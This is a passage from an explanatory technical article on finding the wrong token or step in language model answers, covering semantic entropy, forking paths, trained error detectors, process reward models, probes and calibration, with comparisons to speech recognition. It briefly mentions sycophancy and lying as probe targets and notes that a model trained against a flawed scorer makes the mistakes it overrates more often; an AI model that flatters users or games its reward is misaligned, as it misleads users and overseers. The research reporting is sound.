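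Long texts need more work because resampling can change the topic. The next sentence of a biography may be about the subject's family in one sample and their profession in another, which doesn't indicate doubt about either. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into claims and had a model write questions to which each claim would be the answer. They sampled three new answers per question, computed the entropy over these and the original claim, and averaged the results for each claim's questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this found false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. The method locates an error to within one claim, but a page with 30 claims and three questions for each would need 270 extra answers, plus the comparisons.

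### Branching at every token

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write an answer and then resampled from each token in it. For every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten per position, they sampled 30 continuations and recorded the final answers. Averaging over the alternatives, weighted by their probabilities, gives the distribution of final answers at that point in the text.

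Suppose a model is about to write one of two tokens. The first has a probability of 0.6 and leads to the right answer 90% of the time. The second has a probability of 0.4 and does so 10% of the time. Before the choice, the chance of a right answer is 0.54 + 0.04, or 58%. Afterwards it is either 90% or 10%. A statistical test for sudden changes detects such jumps. The sampled continuations serve the same purpose as the backward sums in a lattice, since they estimate where each branch leads, but the branches never merge and the model has to write out each continuation separately.

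That makes the method expensive. An answer of 150 tokens with two likely options at each needs 9,000 continuations averaging 75 tokens, or 675,000 tokens in all. Bigelow and colleagues report using about a million tokens and $2 per answer, so they analysed only about 30 questions per task. The share of answers with at least one sudden change was 63% for joining the last letters of four names, 43% for exam questions from many subjects, 27% for school mathematics and 0% for tracking a coin.

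The answer to one question was an actress born on June 19, 1972. Robin Tunney, the right answer, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia". From that token on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. A confidence score for the final answer would have been close to 100%, but the branching showed the exact word where the answer went wrong.

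Sometimes the token probability alone would have been enough to mark an error. In a physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote a correct equation followed by an incorrect "9". That token had a probability of 0.54, compared with 0.29 for "8", and the outcomes changed at that point.

But a fork is not always an error. In a school mathematics problem, the most likely answer changed depending on whether GPT-3.5 opened a bracket, although the bracket contained nothing the solution needed. Flagging that fork would send an editor to a harmless punctuation mark. Some errors also cause no jump, because every branch leads to them.

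### Mistakes that every sample repeats

If a wrong word is on every path through a lattice, its posterior is exactly 1. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models similarly repeat a wrong answer when resampled. They sampled 15 answers to each question and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's most probable answer. They tested how well several scores separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from other errors. The table gives the range of areas under the ROC curve across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia.

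| Score | Errors that vary | Errors in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if it is right | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect mistakes that the model makes every time, almost by definition. If all the samples agree, the entropy is 0, and no correct answer can score lower. At best, such a mistake ties with every correct answer, which gives a ROC area of 0.5. Two of the eight values are slightly above 0.5, so the test probably used different samples or groups. The drop in ROC area for token probability is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. A mistake that the model makes every time also tends to get high token probabilities.

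How many errors count as self-consistent depends on the sampling temperature. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1. If a model choosing between two one-token answers gives the wrong one a probability of 0.80 at a temperature of 1, the chance that 15 samples all repeat it is 3.5%. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and the chance that all 15 samples repeat it rises to 40%. Some of these self-consistent errors would therefore have produced differing answers at a higher temperature.

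*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The questions had not been selected for agreement. With five samples per question, the average entropy was close to 0 for both correct answers (0.060) and wrong ones (0.115), and the ROC area was 0.58. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and had already said that it doesn't help in cases like these, where a model has learned something false.

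Larger models don't solve this. Tan and colleagues compared models from 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's errors. If a small model makes 10 self-consistent errors and 40 others, and a large one makes 10 of each, the share rises from 20% to 50%.

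A second model can help, much as a second recogniser helped White and colleagues find words outside the vocabulary. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5 14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a detector on the internal states of both models, which improved detection for all four models.

### Models that reason before they answer

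Newer models often write out a long chain of reasoning before giving an answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used the fact that Qwen3 can work with or without such a chain, with the same weights. He had two sizes of the model answer each question eight times in each mode and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question were identical:

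$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number of them equal to $a$. If five of eight answers are wrong, four of them "12" and one "15", then $C$ is 12/20, or 0.60.

| Benchmark | 8B, no reasoning | 8B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
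| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The first three benchmarks are competition mathematics, and the other two are multiple choice, where wrong answers match more easily. Reasoning raised the figure in all ten comparisons. The model also makes fewer mistakes with reasoning, and those that remain may come from harder questions. But when Althoubi kept only the questions on which each mode made at least two errors, the figure still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions left.

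Agreement among the eight answers nevertheless remained a good signal. With reasoning on, its ROC area on MATH-500 fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the smaller model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the larger one. On the other benchmarks combined, it fell from 0.869 to 0.805 and from 0.893 to 0.830, respectively. These figures are higher than those for semantic entropy on older models, but the questions have short answers that a program can compare exactly, which avoids errors from grouping answers by meaning. Agreement on the final answer also doesn't show which line of the reasoning went wrong.

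The probabilities of the answer tokens were much less reliable. For a single model, the ROC area of their entropy ranged from 0.389 to 0.803, depending on the benchmark. Althoubi's explanation is that the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it, so the probability mostly reflects how firmly the reasoning pointed to that answer. Similarly, the probability of "Dickens" after "Charles" mostly reflects how strongly the first name suggests the surname.

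Althoubi also reports that a high answer log probability can predict errors instead of correct answers. He combined six signals in a weighted sum. For the 8B model, the weight on log probability was 0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it. For the 32B model, the weight was negative in both modes. The negative weights are weaker evidence than they seem, because the other five signals included agreement. They show only that a higher log probability predicts errors among answers with similar values on the other signals.

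Since both modes use the same weights, the comparison isolates the effect of writing out the reasoning. It doesn't measure the effect of post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Althoubi cites one study in which reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced the variety of a model's continuations, and another in which models trained to reason became more overconfident as they reasoned for longer. If those findings are general, post-training weakens both signals, because resampled answers would differ less and wrong answers would more often have high token probabilities.

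Thresholds also transferred poorly between model families. A combination of signals fitted on Google's Gemma 3 models had an expected calibration error of 34.3% on Olmo 3, a family of open reasoning models, compared with 9.7% for one fitted on Olmo 3. Ranking transferred better, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.81 and 0.86 in five of six transfers.

Finally, Althoubi used the scores to choose an answer by giving confident samples more weight in a vote among the eight. He tried 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than an unweighted vote. The weights changed the result in only 1.5% of cases, and the new answer was right in 56.3% of those.

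## How well can a trained detector find the wrong token or step?

A trained detector learns from text in which the errors are already marked. In speech recognition, aligning the output with a reference transcript marks them with almost no extra work. With a language model, someone has to read the answer and decide where it goes wrong, and careful readers often disagree.

### Agreeing on where the error is

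Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected failed answers by small models and looked for the first token where each answer went wrong. Four language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each proposed a token for every answer. The table shows how often at least two of them agreed.

| Task | Same token | Within three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 57.4% | 86.7% |
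| Following instructions | 74.3% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 56.0% | 88.0% |

Human annotators approved 86% to 97% of the proposals that matched within three tokens. Both sets of figures make the models look better than they are. Four models form six pairs, so even if each pair matched independently only 30% of the time, at least one pair would match in 88% of cases. The annotators were checking a suggestion, which is easier than finding the error unaided.

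There was no identifiable wrong token in 43% of the failed programs and 7% of the failed maths solutions. The researchers also searched for a replacement token that would lead to a correct answer, but found none for 37% to 68% of the failures, depending on the task. In speech, changing "leads" to "Leeds" repairs the transcript, but a small model that makes a mistake in a calculation may be unable to finish it even after someone corrects the mistake.

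People agree even less about everyday text. In *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), three annotators read 200 sets of how-to instructions written by language models. The annotators had studied training materials and passed a qualifying test. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.593 on whether the instructions contained a failure serious enough to defeat their purpose, but only 0.307 on where the first such failure was.

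In one example from Chang and colleagues, a model explains how to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment but omits that the seller has to give the other owners 30 days to make an offer. The steps it does give may all be correct, so one annotator could mark the step before the gap and another the step after it. A word that a speech recogniser leaves out causes the same difficulty. Chang and colleagues dropped the error locations and kept only the yes-or-no label.

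High agreement between annotators can be misleading. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), two people agreed on more than 95% of error positions, but their sample contained only answers for which two language models had already agreed about every step. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two annotators checked the runs of AI agents for 17 types of error and agreed on 86.8% of their decisions. Most types are absent from most runs, so the annotators would agree on about 75% of decisions by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.47.

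### A detector that scores every token

Min and colleagues created training data for their detector, TokenHD, by having GPT-4o-mini solve mathematics problems and asking four critic models to copy out every wrong passage. The critics were o4-mini, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. On average, only 64% of the copied passages matched the solution exactly, and for the smallest critic only 27% did. They therefore had o4-mini correct the quotations in up to three rounds, which raised the share of exact matches to 98%.

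Each critic then gives every token a 1 if it overlaps a marked passage and a 0 if it doesn't, and these values are averaged over repeated critiques. The training label is a weighted average of the critics' values. Min and colleagues chose the weights that brought the labels closest to the marks of GPT-5 and o3 on a small set of solutions. The weights were about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for QwQ-32B. A token that only o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mark gets a label of 0.90, and one that only QwQ-32B marks gets 0.09. With equal weights for all four critics, the labels would be 0.50 and 0.25.

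The weighting raised the labels' F1 score against GPT-5 and o3 from 60.2 to 78.2 out of 100. It also biases the training labels towards the judgments of the two models that later grade the detector, although there are too few weights to reproduce much of those models' particular labeling tendencies.

Most tokens are right, so a detector could do fairly well in training by scoring everything close to 0. To prevent this, the training penalty counts the rarer class more heavily:

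$$\ell_i = -\left[\,w_{+}\,a_i\ln s_i + w_{-}\,(1-a_i)\ln(1-s_i)\right]$$

Here $a_i$ is the label of token $i$ and $s_i$ is the detector's score. The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ are the shares of tokens that are probably right and probably wrong, respectively. If 10% of the tokens are wrong, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so a wrong token counts nine times as much as a right one.

The weights improved detection on all four mathematics benchmarks, but they also mean that the scores are not probabilities. If 10% of a group of similar-looking tokens are wrong, the unweighted penalty is lowest when the detector scores them all 0.10, but the weighted penalty is lowest when it scores them all 0.50. Min and colleagues don't report calibration, and anyone who needs probabilities would have to fit a mapping from the scores afterwards, as speech researchers do.

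The next table gives token-level F1 on solutions with errors and the share of tokens flagged in error-free solutions. All the models except the two detectors wrote their criticism as text.

| Model | F1, Math-500 | F1, olympiad maths | False flags, Math-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (grader) | 86.7 | 84.9 | 0.3% |
| o3 (grader) | 82.0 | 79.4 | 0.1% |
| o4-mini | 71.4 | 70.3 | 0.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 52.5 | 0.2% |
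| GPT-4.1 | 46.6 | 49.8 | 1.4% |
| TokenHD, 0.6B | 63.6 | 65.0 | 5.2% |
| TokenHD, 8B | 64.6 | 68.5 | 1.3% |

The smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat QwQ-32B, which has about fifty times as many parameters and contributed to the detector's training labels. The two graders score only in the 80s against a ground truth that includes their own marks, so a detector scoring in the 60s is closer to the practical maximum than it appears.

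On Math-500, the four sizes of detector that Min and colleagues trained all had F1 scores between 63.6 and 64.6, although they write that detection improves consistently with size. The larger detectors clearly raised fewer false alarms. In a correct solution of 500 tokens, the smallest detector would flag about 26 and the largest about 6. The F1 scores leave out correct solutions, so precision in ordinary use would be lower, especially for a model that is usually right. Small differences in F1 are also unreliable, since the 8B detector scored 60.7 on Math-500 at the same thresholds in a later check in the same paper.

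Across four mathematics benchmarks, the 8B detector had an ROC area of 0.87 to 0.90 and an error-side area of 0.74 to 0.80, again measured only on flawed solutions. The ROC areas are in the same range as those of good speech estimators.

TokenHD also scored far above process reward models on this test. The strongest of these, with 72 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 34.6 on Math-500. But the comparison mostly measures how finely each method can mark text, because a process reward model gives one score to a whole step, and Min and colleagues copied that score to every token in the step. If the error takes up 10 tokens of a 40-token step, a model that picks the right step has a precision of 25% and an F1 of 40.

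### Does knowing the location help to fix the error?

Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini its own wrong solutions to Math-500 problems and let it try to correct each one up to three times, with different hints.

| Hint | Corrected | Corrected at the first try |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 16.9% | 8.5% |
| Paragraphs that TokenHD suspects | 19.1% | 8.9% |
| Tokens that TokenHD suspects | 19.9% | 11.4% |
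| The ground-truth marks | 20.3% | 14.4% |

The paper stresses that GPT-4o-mini corrected 98% as many solutions with TokenHD's hints as with the ground-truth marks, but a retry with no location achieved 83%. These percentages fit a test of 236 solutions in which the model corrected 40 with a plain retry, 45 with marked paragraphs, 47 with TokenHD's marked tokens and 48 with the ground-truth marks. Marking tokens instead of paragraphs would then have rescued two more solutions, and even the ground-truth marks only eight more than a plain retry. The location helped more at the first try, but this model could seldom correct an error even when given its location.

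In another test, the detector chose among ten new solutions for each problem that GPT-4o-mini had got wrong. The best rule was to pick the solution containing the token with the lowest error score, which was right 35.2% of the time, compared with 25.8% for a majority vote. One very safe token doesn't show whether there are errors elsewhere in the text. The most likely explanation is that the detector's assessment of the whole solution affects every token's score, which would make the scores less local than they look.

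### What a step score means

A process reward model's score for a step can mean two different things, depending on the labels. Human labellers read each step and decide whether it is correct. The cheaper method cuts the solution off after a step, has a language model finish it many times, and counts how often the final answer is right. In the notation of Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, this estimates

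$$p_t = P(\text{correct final answer}\,|\,q,\,x_{1:t})$$

where $q$ is the question and $x_{1:t}$ are the first $t$ steps. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the estimate is 0.75. It is a rough estimate, because with eight continuations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.18.

The two kinds of label can contradict each other. Suppose a model writes 7 × 8 = 54 and usually corrects the error on the next line. A human marks the step as wrong, but the chance of success may still be 0.9. The first line of an olympiad solution can be correct while the chance of success is only 0.05, because the model usually can't finish the solution. That chance also depends on which model continues the solution. Park and colleagues note that a process reward model doesn't receive this information, so it has to give the same score for strong and weak models.

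Locating errors seems to require human labels or something close to them. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared several ways of training a process reward model and found that training on automatically generated pseudo-labels gave very poor results at finding the first wrong step.

### Finding the first wrong step

The usual test is ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 maths solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step or confirmed that there is none. Its F1 score, unlike the token-level one, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the detector identifies exactly the first wrong step, and the share of correct solutions that it clears. A detector with accuracies of 70% and 90% scores 0.79.

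Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, ran this test on their own company's model, a 27-billion-parameter language model with a new output layer. The layer assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question, such as whether a given step is correct. They compared the model with the softmax probabilities that the same underlying language model gives those answers, and with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. They calibrated each method and set its threshold using 100 labelled solutions.

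| Problems | Softmax | Process reward model | New output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.725 | 0.811 | 0.816 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 0.721 | 0.773 | 0.799 |
| Olympiad | 0.644 | 0.659 | 0.736 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.637 | 0.645 | 0.737 |

All three do worse on the harder problems, and the process reward model's performance drops the most. Agnihotri and Kapoor emphasise that their model did best even though it wasn't trained on step labels. But it is also almost four times the size of the process reward model, so the result doesn't show that such training is unnecessary.

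The comparison with softmax is fairer because both methods start from the same language model. After calibration, their expected calibration errors were almost equal (1.5% for softmax and 1.1% for the new layer). The new layer had a higher ROC area for single steps, 0.972 compared with 0.940, and a higher average F1 score, 0.77 compared with 0.68. A hundred labels were enough to fix the calibration, but the better ranking had to come from the model, as in speech recognition.

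They also tested the locations without human labels. They took 800 failed solutions by a small model and had it retry each one four times from just before the step the detector flagged and four times from just after it. The success rate was 13.3% from before the step and 6.9% from after it. For a randomly chosen step, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%. The flagged steps therefore lowered the model's chance of success, although a step can also do this by leading to a correct but difficult path.

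Finding the first error is harder than judging single steps. On artificial logic problems of 7 to 10 steps in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 judged 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first error in 82.5% of solutions. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested models on records of agents that use software tools. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged 81.6% of steps correctly and found the first error 65.8% of the time.

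Much of the gap could come simply from multiplying per-step accuracies, although both papers treat locating the first error as a more demanding skill. To locate a first error at step three, a detector has to judge three steps correctly in a row. A detector that is 94.1% accurate per step would do this 83% of the time, and one that is 81.6% accurate would judge two steps in a row correctly 67% of the time. A detector therefore needs very high per-step accuracy to find the first error in a long task.

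### Can a model find its own errors?

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) asked eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters to find the first error in their own solutions, which were already known from an answer key to be wrong. In one version, the model wrote its reasoning one step at a time and later gave the number of the first wrong step. In the other, it wrote ordinary continuous reasoning and later quoted the wrong passage. The system then deleted everything from the error onwards and had the model continue from there.

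When the models named a step, the text before it was free of errors in 60% to 80% of cases. When they quoted a passage, the text before it was free of errors in 30% to 45% of cases, because they tended to pick a place after the first mistake. Continuing from error-free text led to a correct answer two to four times as often as continuing from text that contained an error.

Cutting too early also counts as success here, so a model that always marked its first step as wrong would score 100%. The larger models didn't do this, and their choices clustered around the reference location.

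The reference is a weaker point because it came from three other language models, which all chose the same step in only 51% of the numbered solutions and were within one step of each other in 74%. For quoted passages, they agreed in 58% of cases, even when differences of up to a tenth of the solution's length counted as agreement. Some of the advantage of numbered steps may therefore come from a more reliable reference, and some from avoiding problems with quoting, which the critics behind TokenHD also had. The two versions also differ in how the model wrote the solution, so the study doesn't show that numbering the lines of an existing text would help as much.

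Correction raised accuracy by 20 to 40 points when the answer key was used to decide when to stop. This is much more than GPT-4o-mini gained from TokenHD's marks, perhaps because deleting the faulty text works better than asking a model to revise it. But several of the six question sets were multiple choice, and a model that can keep trying until its answer matches the key will sometimes succeed by guessing.

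Without the answer key, the models also had to decide whether their solution was wrong, and they were bad at this. With one check per attempt, they caught 68% of the wrong answers and accepted 67% of the right ones. The procedure turned 10.9% of the initially correct answers into wrong ones and repaired only 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. Requiring nine checks to agree before any correction lowered these rates to 6.0% and 3.5%.

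Sometimes a model judged its answer to be wrong but couldn't find a wrong step in it. Runs that ended this way had spoiled a correct answer 51% of the time and repaired a wrong one 2% of the time. Samanta and colleagues therefore returned to the original answer in these cases, and also when the model had used up its attempts. With this rule, correction did slightly more good than harm at nearly every round.

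### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's hidden states as input. The simplest kind uses the same formula as the output layer that turned Whisper into an estimator, but the language model stays fixed while the probe is trained. Training a probe takes little compute, and the probe can score text as the model reads it.

A probe can use hidden states from a model other than the one that wrote the text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) did this to test whether various models' answers were supported by their source documents. The area under the ROC curve was 0.894 for all tasks pooled, but 0.859 when computed for each task and then averaged. Error rates differ between tasks, so the pooled figure partly measures how well the probe recognises tasks in which errors are common.

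On question answering from a different dataset, the ROC areas were between 0.837 and 0.943, so the ranking still worked on new data. It worked less well on dialogue and summaries. The threshold chosen on the original data also fitted the new data poorly, which is expected when error rates differ widely between datasets. In the three datasets of *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), 6%, 29% and 59% of tokens were marked as hallucinated.

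Probes can do worse than this. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones using the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B. Each probe had a ROC area above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on. Probes for five kinds of truth also worked on one another's statements, but a probe trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, did not work on those five kinds. A probe trained on a particular form of lying had a ROC area of about 0.28 on them, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones.

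A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them, so some direction in the hidden states separates true from false in all of them. Training on one domain may find a different direction that works only there.

### Harder problems and other subjects

On unfamiliar material, the detectors' scores regularly stop matching actual error rates. Their ranking of tokens or steps by likelihood of error stays accurate in some cases but not others, much as in speech recognition.

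The evidence on calibration is clearest for process reward models. Park and colleagues compared these models' scores with the actual success rates of sampled continuations. The scores tended to be too high, especially for weaker models and for AIME, a competition with harder problems than the models had trained on. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, describe the same overestimation a year later.

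Overconfidence has a practical cost when a system uses the score to decide how many solutions to generate. If each solution has a probability $p$ of being right, getting at least one right answer with probability $C$ takes

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

solutions, rounded up. For $C = 0.99$ and a score of 0.5, this gives 7. If the true probability is 0.2, the system needed 21, and its 7 solutions contain a right answer only 79% of the time. The error does no harm if the system only wants the best of a fixed number of solutions, because that depends on the order of the scores.

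Temperature scaling wasn't enough to correct these scores. Park and colleagues instead retrained the last layer of the process reward model on continuations sampled from these language models. The reward model then predicted a range for the chance of success, so that a system could use the lower end as a cautious estimate. Ma and colleagues predicted the whole distribution, which substantially improved calibration on moderate and very hard problems, but only for process reward models that already ranked solutions reliably.

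Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a model that estimated whether a small model's final answers were right, and its ranking and calibration both changed with problem difficulty. On a broad set of maths problems, the ROC area was 0.956 and the scores were slightly too low. On problems that the small model usually failed, the ROC area was 0.89 and the scores were too high. They averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right.

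The drop in ROC area may exaggerate how much worse the detector gets. In a mixed set, a detector can rank many pairs of solutions correctly just because one problem is easy and the other hard. Differences in difficulty help much less in a set of hard problems, so the ROC area can fall even if the detector scores each solution as accurately as before.

They also fitted a calibration mapping on maths and applied it to other subjects. The table shows the expected calibration error for whole answers before and after the mapping.

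| Subject | Their model: before | After | Softmax: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 9.6% | 7.4% | 9.4% | 11.5% |
| Following instructions | 8.6% | 7.5% | 19.9% | 30.0% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 11.8% | 8.8% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Code | 16.2% | 14.2% | 21.1% | 23.3% |

The borrowed mapping made softmax's calibration worse in every subject, though it improved that of the paper's own model. That model was still poorly calibrated on code, where only 74% of the answers with a raw score above 0.9 were right. Fitting the mapping on 100 labelled code answers instead reduced the calibration error to 9.0%.

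Code was also the difficult case for TokenHD. The 8B detector was trained only on maths solutions by GPT-4o-mini, but its F1 did not drop on that model's science and finance answers, where it was 64 to 66. The table shows its results on code and on text by Gemini 2.0 Flash, before and after adding maths solutions by Gemini and code by both models to the training data. False flags are again the share of tokens flagged in correct solutions.

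| Text | F1: maths only | Mixed training | False flags: maths only | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, maths | 64.6 | 64.6 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Code-Elo | 49.4 | 73.6 | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, LiveCodeBench | 41.3 | 70.2 | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| Gemini, maths | 41.4 | 42.5 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini, Code-Elo | 22.4 | 68.2 | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| Gemini, LiveCodeBench | 27.6 | 56.8 | 2.4% | 10.0% |

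Adding code to the training data raised F1 on code by 24 to 46 points without lowering it on maths. Some of this gain may come from calibration. The mixed detector also flags more tokens in correct programs, so the original detector may have ranked code tokens reasonably well but scored them too low for the fixed threshold of 0.5. ROC areas would settle this, but Min and colleagues report them only for maths.

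On Gemini's maths, the extra data barely helped even though they included Gemini's own solutions, so a lack of examples can't be the main problem there. Gemini 2.0 Flash may make subtler mistakes than GPT-4o-mini, or mistakes on which GPT-5 and o3 agree less. Either would be a bad sign for detectors of this kind, since newer models make fewer obvious errors.

Min and colleagues also tried to avoid retraining by averaging the weights of a maths detector and a code detector. The merged detector scored 68.0 on Code-Elo programs written by GPT-4o-mini but only 48.8 on that model's maths.

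Training on unrelated material helps much less than training on the target subject. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision*, 20,000 artificial logic problems raised a model's average F1 on ProcessBench maths from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100, while the process reward model that Agnihotri and Kapoor tested reached 72. The training data for the mixed version of TokenHD and the all-domain probe included examples of every kind of text on which they did well. Their results show that one detector can cover many subjects, but not that it would work on a subject missing from its training data.

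## What happens when a local score becomes a training reward?

If a local score wrongly flags a good passage, an editor can ignore the flag, but training a model on it changes what the model writes. Speech researchers have used word confidence in training for more than twenty years, mostly to choose which of a recogniser's own transcripts to train it on.

### Training a recogniser on its own transcripts

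Wessel and Ney (2005), in *Unsupervised training of acoustic models for large vocabulary continuous speech recognition*, started with a recogniser trained on one hour of transcribed speech. They used it to transcribe 72 hours of other recordings and trained a new recogniser on the result, using a confidence measure to detect likely errors. After several rounds, the word error rate fell from 71.3% to 38.3% on one broadcast news test and from 65.6% to 29.3% on another. Based on the gaps they report, training on manual transcripts of all 72 hours would have reached about 33.5% and 24.7%, so the automatic transcripts gave almost nine-tenths of the improvement possible with manual ones.

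*Semi-supervised DNN training with word selection for ASR* (Veselý, Burget and Černocký, 2017) measured how much of such a gain comes from the confidence scores. The researchers had 11 hours of transcribed Vietnamese telephone speech and 74 hours without transcripts. They transcribed the 74 hours with a first recogniser, whose word error rate was 59.6%. They then trained new recognisers on the manual transcripts plus the automatically transcribed sentences, words or 10-millisecond frames with the highest confidence scores. Finally, they trained each recogniser a little more on the manual transcripts alone.

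| Automatic transcripts used | Word error rate | After the last step |
|---|---|---|
| All, ignoring confidence | 60.1% | 57.6% |
| Most confident sentences | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| Most confident words | 59.1% | 57.1% |
| Most confident frames | 59.1% | 57.1% |
| All, each word weighted by confidence | 58.8% | 56.9% |

Selecting words gave a final error rate 0.4 points lower than selecting sentences. But the extra speech lowered the error rate by 2.0 points even without confidence scores, and word selection lowered it by only another 0.5. On Switchboard, the error rate fell from 26.9% to 23.7% both with word selection and without any confidence scores. Weighting the words brought it down to 23.5%. The Switchboard recogniser started with far fewer errors, which probably left fewer for a filter to remove.

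Veselý and colleagues weighted each word by its confidence raised to a power, and on Vietnamese the best power was 12. A word with a confidence of 0.95 then has a weight of 0.54, and one with 0.68 has a weight of 0.01. These weights are not probabilities of being correct. They also tried a simpler method, which keeps a share of the words equal to the recogniser's accuracy, so a recogniser that gets 40% of words right would learn from the 40% with the highest confidence. This worked on all three datasets they tried.

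*Semi-supervised Training of Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (Veselý, 2017) gives a reason why wrong labels may do more harm now than in Wessel and Ney's time. The older acoustic models described each speech sound separately, so a few wrong examples of one sound had little effect on the others. A neural network divides a fixed total of probability among the sounds, so training on a wrong label also lowers the probability of the correct sound.

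### Choosing data or raising a score

In this kind of training, the confidence score only sets how strongly the recogniser learns from a word. The score is fixed before training starts, and training does not reward the recogniser for raising it. If a wrong word passes the filter, the recogniser learns one wrong label.

Reinforcement learning trains the model to raise the score itself. The model writes an answer, a scorer rates it, and the update makes highly rated text more likely. The cycle then repeats with new answers. If the scorer overrates a certain kind of mistake, the model will make that mistake more often, and the scorer will keep overrating it. Wessel and Ney's repeated rounds had some of this feedback, since each new recogniser wrote new transcripts, but those transcripts still had to fit the recordings.

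### The update for each token

In a policy-gradient method, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, the change to the model's parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives token $y_t$ after the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better than expected the outcome was. Training makes the token more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When the whole answer gets one reward, $A_t$ is the same at every token. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) notes that a single reward at the end of a sentence is equivalent to a uniform reward for its tokens.

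A penalty makes the model less likely to repeat what it wrote, but doesn't identify the correct alternative. Suppose the model gives the year "1912" a probability of 0.60, "1913" 0.30 and "1921" 0.10, and it writes "1912". The gradient of the written token's log-probability is 1 − p for that token's logit and −p for each of the others, where p is the token's own probability. With an advantage of −1 and a step size of 1, the logits change by −0.40, +0.30 and +0.10. The new probabilities are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, so most of the lost probability goes to "1913", whether or not that is the right year.

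The penalty also has little effect on a token the model is sure of. If "1912" had a probability of 0.99, the same update would lower it only to 0.9898. Correcting a confident error therefore takes many penalties, even when a detector finds the error every time.

### An imperfect detector against one penalty for everything

Suppose a model writes a 400-token answer with 8 wrong tokens. A detector with a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.4 flags 12 tokens on average.

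| | Penalty for flagged tokens | Penalty for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tokens penalised | 4.8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Right tokens penalised | 7.2 of 392 | 392 of 392 |
| Right tokens for each wrong one | 1.5 | 49 |

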